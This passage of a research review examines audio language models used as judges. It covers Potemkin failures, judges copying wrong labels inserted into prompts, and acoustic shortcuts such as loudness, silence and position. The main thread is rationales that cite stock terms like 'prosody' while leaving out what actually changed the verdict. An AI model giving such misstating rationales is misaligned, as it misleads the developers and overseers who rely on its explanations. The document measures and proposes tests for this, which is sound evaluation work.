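- The response-mapping probe gives the judge the transcript and the correct emotion in writing, with no sound, and asks which reply fits.
- The judgment probe is the pointwise test itself.

Each probe can succeed or fail, which gives eight possible outcomes.

| Perception | Response mapping | Judgment | Interpretation |
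|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The judge lacks both skills |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | It didn't hear the emotion |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | It heard the emotion but couldn't match it to a reply |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | It has both skills but didn't combine them |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | It was right by accident |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | It was right without recognising the emotion |
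| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | It was right without being able to match emotion to reply |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Its judgment is reliable |

Miller and colleagues call the fourth outcome a Potemkin failure, after the villages that were supposedly all façade.

One of their longer items shows how the probes work. A user asks a voice assistant for a cheap seafood restaurant, and the assistant finds none. The user then asks about Chinese restaurants, an address, a hotel, free wifi and whether the hotel's bathrooms are clean. The assistant gives a mixed answer about the bathrooms, and the user ends with "Okay, that's all I need for now." The item has two versions with the same words. In one, the user sounds happy at first and frazzled from the second request onwards, while in the other the user sounds happy until the closing line. One candidate reply apologises for not finding a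 seafood restaurant, and the other apologises for the unclear answer about the bathrooms.

Suppose the judge hears the version with the late change. In the perception probe, it has to label all seven of the user's turns, and it correctly marks the first six as happy and the last as frazzled. In the response-mapping probe, it reads the conversation with those labels and correctly chooses the apology about the bathrooms. But when it hears the recording and the two replies, it chooses the apology about the seafood, which is a Potemkin failure. If it had marked the sixth turn as frazzled too, it would have failed the perception probe, even though it placed the change only one turn early. This is a strict standard, since Gemini 3 Pro labelled 88.9% of single turns correctly but would get all seven right only 44% of the time if its errors were independent.

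The next table gives accuracy on the shorter items when the judge is told to focus on tone. The last column is from an extra test in which the judge first names the emotion, then picks a reply using only the transcript and its own label.

| Judge | Pairwise | Pointwise | Perception | Response mapping | Own label, then text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.0 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 96.6 | 74.3 |
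| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 60.1 | 82.0 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.1 | 58.7 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 92.6 | 56.1 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 46.1 | 47.9 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 64.7 |

(The pairwise figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers only 93 of the 189 items.)

Gemini 3 Pro had Potemkin failures on 19% of all items, meaning that it passed both the perception and response-mapping probes but failed the final judgment. These failures were 26% of the items where it passed both probes. It therefore passed both probes on about 73% of all items (19/26), and passed both probes and the final judgment on about 54%. The other 11 points of its 65.3% score on final judgments came from items where it had failed at least one of the two probes.

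The 26% figure probably overstates how often the model failed to combine its skills, because the perception probe has only two options and the model can pass it by guessing. If Gemini 3 Pro either recognized the emotion or guessed at random, an accuracy of 76.5% means that it recognized the emotion in 53% of the recordings and guessed correctly on another 23.5%. These correct guesses would make up 31% of its passes. On those recordings, its final judgment would also be a guess and would be wrong about half the time, which alone would produce a failure rate of about 15%.

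The last column is better evidence that the judges fail to use information in the recording. Gemini 3 Pro was right 74.3% of the time when it wrote down the emotion first and then worked from text, 9 points more than when it judged the recording directly. The gain was about 18 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These three models could extract more information about the voice than they used in their direct verdicts. GPT-4o gained little from the extra step, mainly because it often didn't recognise the emotion. Its pointwise accuracy is only 5 points below Gemini 3 Flash's, but its errors have a different cause.

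People can solve the items, though not all of them do so easily. Five annotators each judged 50 of the shorter items in the pointwise format, and their accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%. The lowest scores came from people who weren't native speakers of English. A score of 62% on 50 items has a standard error of about 7 points, so Gemini 3 Pro's 65.3% is no worse than the weakest annotator's. Miller and colleagues attribute the range to differences between listeners and don't treat the scores as a human ceiling. The result would also be consistent with some of the synthetic emotions being unclear. (When they replaced the synthetic voices with the actors' recordings, the eight outcomes occurred in similar proportions.)

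Human scores varied less on the longer conversations, where five annotators scored between 88% and 92%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.0%, although it reached 79.4% in the pairwise test. Part of the gap between humans and models is unrelated to sound, since Gemini 3 Pro chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time even with every emotion written out.

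The prompts in this study asked for reasoning before each choice, so every choice came with a rationale. Miller and colleagues scored only the choices, but the choices also limit which rationales can be true. If a judge picks the same reply for an angry and a sad voice, it cannot truthfully say in either rationale that the user's tone decided the choice.

### When the prompt contains an answer

In *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026), Chandra, Miller and colleagues proposed giving the judge a written description of the recording, so that it doesn't have to rely on poor hearing. Software measures the recording and describes the words, the voice quality and the way of speaking, and a text model judges from that description. The model can read that the pitch is high instead of having to recognise it from the audio. Its rationales are also easier to check, because the description contains all the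 information the judge had about the sound. There is reason to expect gains from this approach, because in the pain study Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better at comparing two clips from written measurements than from the audio.

But Park and colleagues point out that such descriptions can include a label from a specialist classifier trained on the same question the judge has to answer. If the judge then does well, it may only have copied the label. They tested this with 240 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in eight emotions, so guessing gives 12.5%. Their descriptions contained the transcript, some details about the speaker, and phrases such as "mean pitch is high". Without a label, the judges scored between 13% and 19%. With the classifier's label, five of the six judges scored 80%, exactly the classifier's own accuracy. (GPT-4o replaced GPT-Audio in these conditions because GPT-Audio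 doesn't accept prompts without sound.) In this version of the method, nearly all the benefit came from the label rather than the acoustic description.

They then put a wrong label in the description and gave the judges the recording as well. They did the same with clips in English, French, German and Japanese, asking the judges which language the speaker used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

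| Judge | Emotion, recording only | Emotion, recording and wrong label | Language, transcript only | Language, recording and wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-Audio | 29 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13 | 5 | 47 | 64 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 38 | 96 | 97 |
| Voxtral-Small | 17 | 0 | 99 | 72 |

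When given the wrong emotion label, five of the six judges scored 10% or less, even though they also had the recording. Gemini 3 Flash had been right almost half the time with the recording alone.

Trusting the label isn't necessarily foolish. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and the judge's own hearing is right 47% of the time, then when they disagree, the odds in favour of the classifier are

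$$\frac{0.80 \times (1 - 0.47)}{(1 - 0.80) \times 0.47} \approx 4.5 \text{ to } 1$$

assuming that their errors are independent and equally spread over the other emotions. (The judges had no way of knowing how accurate the classifier was.) For someone reading the rationale, it makes no difference whether the deference was reasonable. The verdict came from the label, and a sentence about a tense, raised voice would misstate the reason for it.

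Four of the judges almost always rejected the wrong language labels. Park and colleagues conclude that a judge copies a label only when it can't work out the answer from the audio. The language results support this only weakly, because the description also included a transcript. If the transcript is in French, a judge can reject the label "German" without using the recording, and five of the six judges identified the language from the transcript alone at least 96% of the time. Voxtral-Small recognised the language from the recording alone only 3% of the time but still rejected most of the wrong labels, so it must have been relying on the transcript.

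Another of their experiments avoids this problem by giving the judge only the recording and a suggested label. They measure how often the judge repeats the label when it is wrong:

$$\text{RF} = \frac{\text{answers that repeat the wrong label}}{\text{clips with a wrong label}}$$

This is the reference-follow rate. A judge can also land on the wrong label by chance, so they correct for that with

$$\text{corrected RF} = \frac{\text{RF} - \frac{1}{K-1}}{1 - \frac{1}{K-1}}$$

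where *K* is the number of possible answers, and they set negative results to zero. When the label came before the question, Gemini 3 Flash repeated the wrong emotion for 68% of the clips. With eight emotions, the chance level is 1/7, or 0.143, so the corrected rate is (0.68 − 0.143)/0.857, or 0.63.

When the prompt mislabeled a recording's language, Gemini 3 Flash never repeated the wrong label, and four of the other five judges repeated it no more often than chance. This is better evidence that judges can rely on a recording when the prompt contradicts it. But a recording's language is evident mostly from its words, so this result doesn't show that the judges would also rely on the recording when the prompt mislabels tone of voice.

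How often the judges repeated a wrong label also depended heavily on where it appeared in the prompt. GPT-Audio repeated the wrong emotion 45% of the time when the label came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. Although Audio Flamingo 3 could identify the language of a recording 99% of the time without help, it repeated a wrong language label for 89% of the clips when the label was in the scoring instructions, compared with 7% when the label came before the question.

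### Text bias and other shortcuts

A judge shows text bias when it copies a wrong emotion label supplied as text, even though the recording is available, or when it picks a reply based on the user's words although the question is about the user's tone. Choosing by position is a different failure, because a judge that always picks the same position ignores the words as much as the sound. Preferring longer replies isn't text bias either when the question is about content, because the judge should then be assessing the words. GPT-4o's trouble with emotions isn't mainly text bias, because the model mostly fails to recognise them. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's preference for noisy clips isn't text bias, because it depended on the sound.

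Accuracy alone often can't separate these failures. In the pointwise test by Miller and colleagues, a judge scores 50% whether it always picks the first reply or always picks the reply whose wording it prefers. To tell these apart, an engineer could test each of the two voices with the replies in both orders. A judge that picks the same position all four times is choosing by position, and one that picks the same reply all four times is choosing by something in the words or the reply. The verdict depends on how the user spoke only if the judge's choice changes with the voice in both orders.

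The kind of failure also determines how a rationale is likely to mislead and how to detect it. A judge that copied the label "angry" from the prompt will probably describe an angry voice. Its rationale will match the prompt, so to detect the copying, a reader has to listen to the recording or run the judge again without the label. A position-locked judge justifies choosing whichever clip is in its favoured position, so it may praise a clip's natural rhythm in one order and criticise the same clip in the other. A reader has to compare the two rationales to notice the problem. Averaging the two verdicts produces a tie, which removes the position bias but doesn't show which clip is better.

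It is harder to expose an explanation that cites a cue that is really in the recording but had no effect on the verdict. A judge like Gemini 3 Pro may correctly report that the user sounds sad, and its verdict might not change when the replies are swapped. The engineer would have to play the same words in an angry voice to find out that the judge would still pick the same reply.

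## Whether a judge's rationale names what changed its verdict

In September 2026, Huo and colleagues tested whether judges' rationales include the causes of their verdicts. They altered one property of a recording at a time, measured how the verdicts changed, and searched the rationales for any mention of the alteration. Five of the six judges write rationales: the fine-tuned judges SpeechJudge-GRM, UniSRM and SQ-LLM, and the general models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sixth, SpeechJudge-BTRM, only scores single recordings, so the comparisons below exclude it.

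Huo and colleagues looked for acoustic shortcuts. An acoustic shortcut is an easily detected property of the sound that sways the verdict although it is irrelevant to what the judge should assess, or that influences the judge much more than it influences human listeners.

### Louder, wordier and happier clips

For the loudness test, the researchers synthesised 80 sentences, set them all to the same volume, and made copies 3 or 6 decibels louder or quieter. The wording test used 149 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a simplified version with the same meaning. In one pair, "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" replaces a wordier original. The emotion test used recordings of ten people, who each spoke the same 20 sentences in a neutral, happy, sad and angry voice.

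Each judge compared the two clips of a pair in both orders. A win for the changed clip counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an average of 0.5 means no preference. Fifteen people also gave 449 verdicts on a sample of 60 pairs.

| Changed clip | Mean of five judges | Range across judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 0.578 | 0.541–0.616 | 0.612 |
| Richer wording | 0.707 | 0.570–0.846 | 0.547 |
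| Happy, against neutral | 0.531 | 0.470–0.598 | 0.407 |
| Sad, against neutral | 0.403 | 0.328–0.555 | 0.217 |

All five judges preferred the louder clip, but so did the listeners, by at least as much. Huo and colleagues still count loudness as a shortcut because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. That seems right for a judge meant to rate a speech synthesiser, but less obviously right for one meant to predict what people will like. The clips also started rather quiet, at −30 LUFS (a standard unit of loudness). The extra 6 decibels brought them close to the −23 LUFS of the emotion recordings, so people may just have found the louder versions more comfortable.

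Richer wording is a better example of a shortcut, since the listeners had no clear preference. To check whether the judges just preferred longer clips, the researchers lengthened the short sentence. Adding silence gave it a preference of 0.41 over the original, and saying it twice gave it 0.46. The richer sentence was still preferred at 0.70 over a short one padded to the same duration, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence it made almost no difference (0.701 before, 0.695 after).

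The averages for padding depend heavily on one judge, though. UniSRM's preference for the added silence was only 0.082, while the other four judges averaged 0.49. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the richer sentence was 0.664 over the short one but only 0.544 over the padded one, so length may explain much of this preference. A richer sentence also differs from a simplified one in many ways besides its content. For instance, it gives the synthesiser more varied material to speak, which could make the voice sound better.

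The emotion results need a correction for position. On these pairs, the preference for the emotional clip changed by 0.68 on average when Gemini 3.1 Pro heard the clips in the other order, and by 0.80 for UniSRM. Averaging the two orders pulls such a judge towards 0.5. If position decided 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's pairs, the sum used earlier for position-locked judges gives it a preference for the sad clip of about 0.10 on the rest, compared with 0.372 overall. By this estimate Gemini 3.1 Pro was harsher on sad voices than the listeners were, although the table makes the judges as a group look more lenient. The same sum gives it a preference of about 0.68 for happy voices, much further from the listeners' 0.407 than its uncorrected 0.558. (The estimate is rough because 0.68 is an average over all three emotions. The listeners' own result for happy voices comes from only 15 pairs and isn't clearly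 different from 0.5.)

Most of these preferences were weak or absent when the judges scored one clip at a time. For example, SQ-LLM gave the reference and the version 6 decibels louder the same score, but preferred the louder one at 0.591 when it heard both.

### Searching the rationales for the cause

Before reading the rationales, Huo and colleagues drew up a list of words for each change. The loudness list covers loudness, volume, quietness, amplitude, level and decibels. The emotion list has words for each mood but leaves out general terms like "tone" and "expressive", which could apply to any voice.

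Only UniSRM's rationales were checked for loudness words. None used "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and 0.94% used "amplitude", "dB" or "level". For wording, terms about length appeared in 0% to 3% of the rationales from UniSRM, SpeechJudge-GRM and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and terms about richer content appeared in none. For emotion, the rationales checked were for single clips, and their emotion words identified the right mood in only three of 16 combinations of judge and mood.

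How bad these rates are depends on how often the change affected a verdict. If loudness decided one verdict in ten, a perfectly faithful judge would name it about one time in ten. The preferences in the comparisons give a lower limit. Verdicts that don't depend on the change will favour the changed clip as often as they count against it once the judge has heard both orders, so the surplus must come from verdicts that do depend on it. For a preference *p*, the surplus is

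$$\text{wins} - \text{losses} = 2p - 1$$

with a negative result when the change counts against a clip. The table applies this to UniSRM, the only judge whose rationales the researchers searched for all three of these changes.

| Change | Preference for the changed clip | Verdicts that depended on it, at least | Rationales that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 0.575 | 15% | under 1% |
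| Richer wording | 0.846 | 69% | 3% or less |
| One second of silence at each end | 0.069 | 86% | about 1% |

The strongest evidence against the rationales comes from the silence test, which Huo and colleagues treat only as a side test. The two clips contained the same speech, and UniSRM rejected the padded one almost every time, but its rationales almost never included words for silence or padding. This assumes the rationales came from the comparisons, not from scoring single clips, where adding silence barely changed UniSRM's scores. Huo and colleagues give more attention to the loudness result, but it is weaker evidence because even a faithful judge might have named loudness in only 15% of its rationales.

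The rationales instead used a small stock of words such as "naturalness", "prosody", "intonation", "clarity" and "robotic". For loudness and silence, every UniSRM rationale used at least one such general term. These terms appear whatever happens to the recording, so a reader can't learn from them what changed. UniSRM's training makes this vocabulary likely, because *UniSRM* describes an output format with a score and a short explanation for each of several fixed aspects of the speech. Gemini's wording did vary with its scores, which were about 2.5 points higher, out of 10, when its rationales used words like "expressive" than when they used words like "monotone". A developer could tell from Gemini's rationales which clips scored well, but not whether volume affected the scores.

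As in the museum example, a rationale that credits the louder clip with better prosody is false as well as underspecified, given the usual meaning of "prosody". Reading what the rationales claim about each clip's prosody, instead of counting words, would show how many are false.

### Repetition, the partial exception

Judges did better when the changed clip was a short sentence spoken twice. Four of them named the repetition in 5.7% to 27.9% of their rationales, and Huo and colleagues also report how often the repeated clip lost when the rationale named the repetition and when it didn't. From these figures we can work out what share of the losses came with a rationale that named it:

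$$P(\text{named} \mid \text{lost}) = \frac{P(\text{named})\,P(\text{lost} \mid \text{named})}{P(\text{lost})}$$

| Judge | Named the repetition | Lost, when named | Lost, when not named | Share of losses that named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.9% | 16.9% | 2.3% | 74% |
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 21.8% | 78.5% | 59.7% | 27% |
| UniSRM | 10.5% | 80.6% | 45.1% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.7% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 5% |

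Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much better in the last column than it does by naming rate. It called nearly all of these pairs a tie, but when it did mark the repeated clip down, its rationale mentioned the repetition 74% of the time. That figure is based on about 19 cases, so it could easily be off by 20 points. SpeechJudge-GRM has a similar naming rate, but in most of the cases where it marked the repeated clip down, it didn't mention the repetition.

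Some of those omissions may be justified. In the wording comparisons, SpeechJudge-GRM chose the second clip in 91.6% of the verdicts that weren't ties. If it does the same here, the repeated clip lost many times because it came first, and a rationale that attributed the loss to the repetition would have been wrong. A faithful rationale would have cited the clip's position, which none of the word lists would have counted.

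### A sad voice marked down as robotic

One of SpeechJudge-GRM's more specific rationales concerns two clips of the same speaker saying "One two three, where is your breakfast", one in a neutral voice and one in a sad voice. The judge gives the neutral clip 9 out of 10 and the sad one 2. The rationale describes the sad clip as flat, slow and full of unnatural pauses, and concludes that it sounds artificial and robotic.

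Huo and colleagues accept that the judge identified audible differences, but object that it treated them as defects in the speech without accounting for how a sad person might talk. The judge's conclusion is also wrong because a human spoke both sentences.

This rationale fails the word-list test for naming the emotion. But "flat, slow and full of pauses" is more informative to a developer than "sad", and it can be tested. An engineer could slow down the neutral clip, lengthen its pauses and see whether its score drops. If it does, the rationale was faithful, even though the judge drew a bad conclusion from what it heard. The low preference for sad voices isn't peculiar to this judge. The listeners chose the sad clip even less often than the judges did, though they might not have called it robotic.

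### Reasons a word might be missing

A word list can miss a cue that the judge described in other words. The judge might call a louder voice "fuller" or "more present", or describe silence at the start of a clip as "hesitant pacing". In his comparison of classifiers for text models, Young found that a panel of language models recognised an acknowledgement in about a third of the cases that his search patterns had missed, and in nearly half for one model, Nemotron-Nano-9B. Misses on that scale would matter for repetition, but they wouldn't change the conclusion about silence in UniSRM's rationales. The list would have had to miss nearly all of the mentions for the true rate to be 86% rather than about 1%.

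Word lists can also produce false matches. "Level" is on the loudness list, but a rationale might say that two clips have the same level of clarity. For *Lie to Me*, Young tested his patterns on answers that the models had given without any hint, so every match was false. A judge's rationales could be tested the same way, by searching those it wrote for pairs of equally loud clips. Another language model may not read the rationales accurately either. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), one such grader found only 31% of the acknowledgements that human annotators had marked.

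A judge may also leave a cue out of its rationale because it can't report the cue, even though it represents it internally. Asking the judge directly which clip is louder, as Sun and colleagues did, would help check this. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 90% on such questions in the study of pain in the voice, so it could presumably have named loudness if loudness had affected a verdict. But the loudness words were counted only for UniSRM, and nobody seems to have asked UniSRM which clip was louder.

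### Scoring the verdict and the reason together

Most of the audit compares a change's average effect on verdicts with how often, on average, the judge names the change, so it can't show whether the judge named the change in the cases where it affected the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, which tested six text judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. They labelled one of two answers as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels.

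When judging stories, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the "new" one by 71 percentage points and never mentioned its date, so none of its reasons disclosed the date's effect. When Qwen3-235B judged answers to factual questions, the date labels moved its choices by 32 points and it mentioned them in 57% of its reasons. These figures don't show whether it mentioned the labels in the cases where they changed its choice. The same judge mentioned the writers' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points, so its reasons suggested a bias that hardly showed in its choices.

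One test of a rationale looks only at cases where an edit changed the verdict. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) did this for text by inserting a word into the input and, if the prediction changed, checking whether the new explanation contained that word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model can pass by repeating its whole input every time. A speech judge could pass in much the same way by mentioning loudness, pace, pitch and pauses in every rationale. Siegel and colleagues instead correlate the size of the change in the prediction with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, so a model scores well only if it mentions words more often when they change the prediction more.

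On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations mentioned an inserted word in about 76% of the cases where the word changed the prediction. They mentioned it nearly as often when it had no effect, so the correlation between mention and effect was only 0.08. On another task, they mentioned the word in about 71% of the cases where it changed the prediction, but the correlation was 0.41.

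A version for speech judges might go like this:

1. Take two voices reading the same sentence at equal loudness, and record the judge's verdict in both orders.
2. Make the losing voice 6 decibels louder and ask again.
3. Repeat the first step with nothing changed, to see how often the verdict changes by itself.
4. Have people mark whether the new rationale gives loudness as a reason for the verdict, in whatever words.

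In this invented example, two judges each assess 100 pairs. For each judge, the louder copy changes 20 verdicts, and 20 rationales give loudness as a reason.

| Invented outcome | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed, loudness named | 18 | 4 |
| Verdict changed, loudness not named | 2 | 16 |
| Verdict unchanged, loudness named | 2 | 16 |
| Verdict unchanged, loudness not named | 78 | 64 |

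An audit that reported only totals couldn't tell these judges apart. A simple score that can is

$$\text{naming gap} = P(\text{named} \mid \text{changed}) - P(\text{named} \mid \text{unchanged})$$

For Judge A, this is 18/20 − 2/80, or 87.5 percentage points. For Judge B, it is 4/20 − 16/80, or zero, so a developer can't tell from Judge B's mentions of loudness whether loudness affected its verdict.

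A related test on images shows why the third step is needed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used editing software to remove an object from a photograph, and Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer 9.4% of the time. When the software processed the same photographs without removing anything, the model still changed its answer 3.6% of the time. More than a third of the changed answers may therefore have been unrelated to the object's removal.

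The same study is also relevant to when a judge should write its rationale. Across eight models, explanations written after the answer correlated more strongly with the effect of the missing object than reasoning written before it. The average correlations were 0.30 for explanations written after and 0.20 for reasoning written before on one dataset, and 0.26 and 0.13 on the other. An explanation can evidently name a cause of an answer without having influenced the answer. It is unknown whether this holds for audio judges.

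Even the paired test can wrongly fail a good rationale. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* warns that an edit may work indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the input. For example, extra volume might make a faint breath easier to hear, and the judge might then praise the breath as lifelike. Its rationale would correctly name the breath, but the test would still fail it for not mentioning loudness. An engineer could check for this by removing the breath and repeating the comparison.

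The test also needs many pairs. If loudness decides about 15% of verdicts, the minimum for UniSRM, collecting 100 changed verdicts takes nearly 700 pairs, and probably more when the two voices differ in other ways. Using the judge's probabilities for each verdict would help, because a shift from 55% to 70% would count even if the judge still preferred the same clip. With UniSRM, silence at the ends of a clip would be an easier place to start, because it changed most of the verdicts and people can easily agree on whether a rationale mentions it.

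## What makes models use and report the sound

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on written science questions raised its score on questions about audio, so a higher score doesn't show that a model relies more on the sound. A remedy for text bias or invented reasons can improve a model's answers, its dependence on acoustic evidence, or the truth of its rationales. Accuracy measures only the answers. To measure dependence, researchers have to change the sound while keeping the words the same. To test the rationales, they have to compare them with the recording or with whatever changed the model's verdict.

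### Passing on more of what the encoder detects

Some acoustic detail weakens before it reaches the language model. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, found this in Audio Flamingo 3. Probes could often compare pitch, loudness and speed better from the encoder's earlier and middle layers than from its last layer, which is normally the only one that the language model receives. Their remedy is to pass on a mixture:

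$$Z = \sum_l \alpha_l \, P_l(H_l)$$

Here *H* is the output of encoder layer *l*, *P* is that layer's projector, and the weights α add up to 1. A small text network sets the weights based on the question, so the model can use different layers for a question about pitch than for one about age.

VoxParadox is a benchmark of 2,000 multiple-choice questions covering ten tasks, including judging age, emotion, pitch, intonation and the number of speakers. In each clip, the words describe the sound falsely, as when an elderly voice says "I am a child." On average, twelve models chose the answer that matched the words 64.3% of the time and the right answer 15.3% of the time. Playing the clips backwards makes the words unintelligible but preserves properties like pitch and loudness. This raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 17.4% to 38.8%, so the words had been keeping the model from using some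 of the evidence in the sound.

Pang and colleagues trained the models on other data, first by ordinary fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, the model gets a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, and training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

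where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π with the subscript "ref" is the probability before this training, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more than it used to. In this case, the preferred answer fits the sound and the rejected one fits the words. The table gives accuracy on VoxParadox and on the questions about voices in MMSU.

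| Training | Audio Flamingo 3, VoxParadox | Audio Flamingo 3, MMSU | Qwen2-Audio, VoxParadox | Qwen2-Audio, MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 37.7 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 40.3 | 45.6 | 44.5 | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuning with mixed layers | 60.0 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| Mixed layers and DPO | 65.2 | 54.8 | 72.3 | 63.3 |

If the answer given in the words is always wrong, a model could reduce the DPO loss by learning to reject that answer, without using the voice. Rejecting it gives perfect accuracy with two options and leaves a one-in-three guess with four. After layer mixing, DPO added 5.2 and 3.7 points on VoxParadox, but it added only 0.7 points on MMSU for Audio Flamingo 3 and lowered Qwen2-Audio's MMSU score by 1.9 points. This is roughly what one would expect if part of the gain came from learning to reject the spoken answer.

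The results for the mixed layers are more convincing because the layers added 9 and 16 points on MMSU, where the words don't systematically name a wrong answer. But the gains were uneven. Qwen2-Audio with both changes reached 100% on comparing pitch and only 30.0% on recognising speakers, up from 24.5%. The changes improved the answers and, on VoxParadox, probably made the models rely more on the sound. The questions are multiple choice, so they don't test rationales.

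### Training a model to use cues it already has

A richer input won't help much if the language model doesn't use it. To address this, Peng and colleagues trained small additions to the layers where cues became harder to read in Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They used 103,878 questions about 219 hours of audio.

Their way of measuring dependence is as useful as the training. They have Whisper transcribe a recording and a speech synthesiser read the transcript aloud, which keeps the words but replaces the voice and removes the background sound. The model answers the same question about both versions, and the difference is the recording gain:

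$$S = \text{accuracy on the original} - \text{accuracy on the synthetic reading}$$

A second measure, *H*, is how much a model's accuracy improves when it gets the original recording as well as the transcript. Synthetic speech may mislead a model in ways the original recording would not, and a transcript may change how the model uses the audio, but neither problem affects both measures.

The table covers global questions, such as those about emotion or the speaker, and local questions, such as which word the speaker stressed. Accuracy on synthetic readings equals accuracy on the originals minus *S*.

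| Model and questions | Original, before | Original, after | Synthetic, before | Synthetic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B, global | 34.7 | 53.6 | 35.1 | 41.0 |
| Gemma-4 12B, local | 35.4 | 66.2 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, global | 56.7 | 69.5 | 38.4 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, local | 34.0 | 78.4 | 32.2 | 39.5 |

After training, the models' scores rose by 13 to 44 points on the originals but by only 1 to 7 points on the synthetic readings. If the models had only learned the question formats or the most common answers, the two gains would have been about the same. *H* also rose in every case. This is the best evidence among these studies that training can make a model depend more on acoustic evidence. On local questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.4% against 75.4%), although only the Qwen model had been trained on matching question formats.

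Training on acoustic questions can damage other abilities. Without a safeguard, accuracy on questions about the words fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen. Peng and colleagues prevented this with 16,000 questions, mostly about what speakers said, on which the model had to stay close to its original answers:

$$L = L_{\text{acoustic questions}} + 16 \times \text{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{trained}})$$

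KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. With this addition, accuracy on the words stayed within a point of the original. In earlier work by Billa and by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on conflicts could also lower accuracy when the inputs agreed or the model had only audio.

The training transfers unevenly to new kinds of questions. When Peng and colleagues left gender and word stress out of Gemma's training, the recording gain on those tasks still rose about 60% as much as it did with full training. But on seven conversational tasks about emotion and sarcasm, whose formats weren't in the training, Gemma lost 4.1 points on average and Qwen gained 4.3.

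Another approach is to design the reward so that the model has to listen. In their study of voice agents, Zhang and colleagues paired recordings of the same command, one spoken by the device's wearer and one by a distant bystander. The model should carry out the wearer's command and ignore the bystander's. It gets +1 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one, and the reinforcement learning compares answers from both recordings in a pair. A model that always carries out the command averages zero, so it can't do well from the words alone.

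The trained model can still use the wrong part of the sound. The bystander's command also comes after a 600-millisecond pause and with an echo, and the echo alone made the model ignore 60% of the wearer's own commands, although the task's rules do require it to ignore distant commands. Supervised training on the same kind of pairs came before the paired reward and accounted for most of the improvement. In a single run, the paired reward raised the rate at which the model correctly ignored people talking to themselves from 52.0% to 60.0%, but no comparison showed whether the pairing mattered.

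Methods that don't train the model have helped less. Back-patching brought small gains at best. Zhang and colleagues adapted three systems to guide Qwen3-Omni's reasoning, and these ignored at most 6% of the bystanders' commands.

### Teaching a model to reject invented sounds

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AHA*, used DPO to reduce false descriptions. For recordings with several sounds, they had text models write wrong answers from the captions, for example by reversing two events, changing a count or adding a sound. Ten volunteers then picked the most representative wrong answer for each question. The chosen answers are called hard negatives because they read as fluently as the right answer, which came from the caption.

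On their own test, Qwen2.5-Omni's errors fell in all four categories.

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a sound | 70.6% | 53.8% |
| Inventing or misnaming a sound | 70.6% | 64.1% |
| Getting the order wrong | 30.5% | 15.9% |
| Getting a count or duration wrong | 69.6% | 52.6% |

The model improved least on the error that matters most for invented reasons, inventing or misnaming a sound, which it still did in almost two-thirds of cases. On general benchmarks, it gained 1.3 points on MMAU and 1.6 on MMAR.

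The preferred answers come from captions and the rejected ones from text models, so a model might tell them apart by style. If text models tend to write longer sentences than those in captions, preferring short answers would reduce the loss even if the model ignored the recording. Repeating the training with silent recordings would show how much of the improvement depends on the sound.

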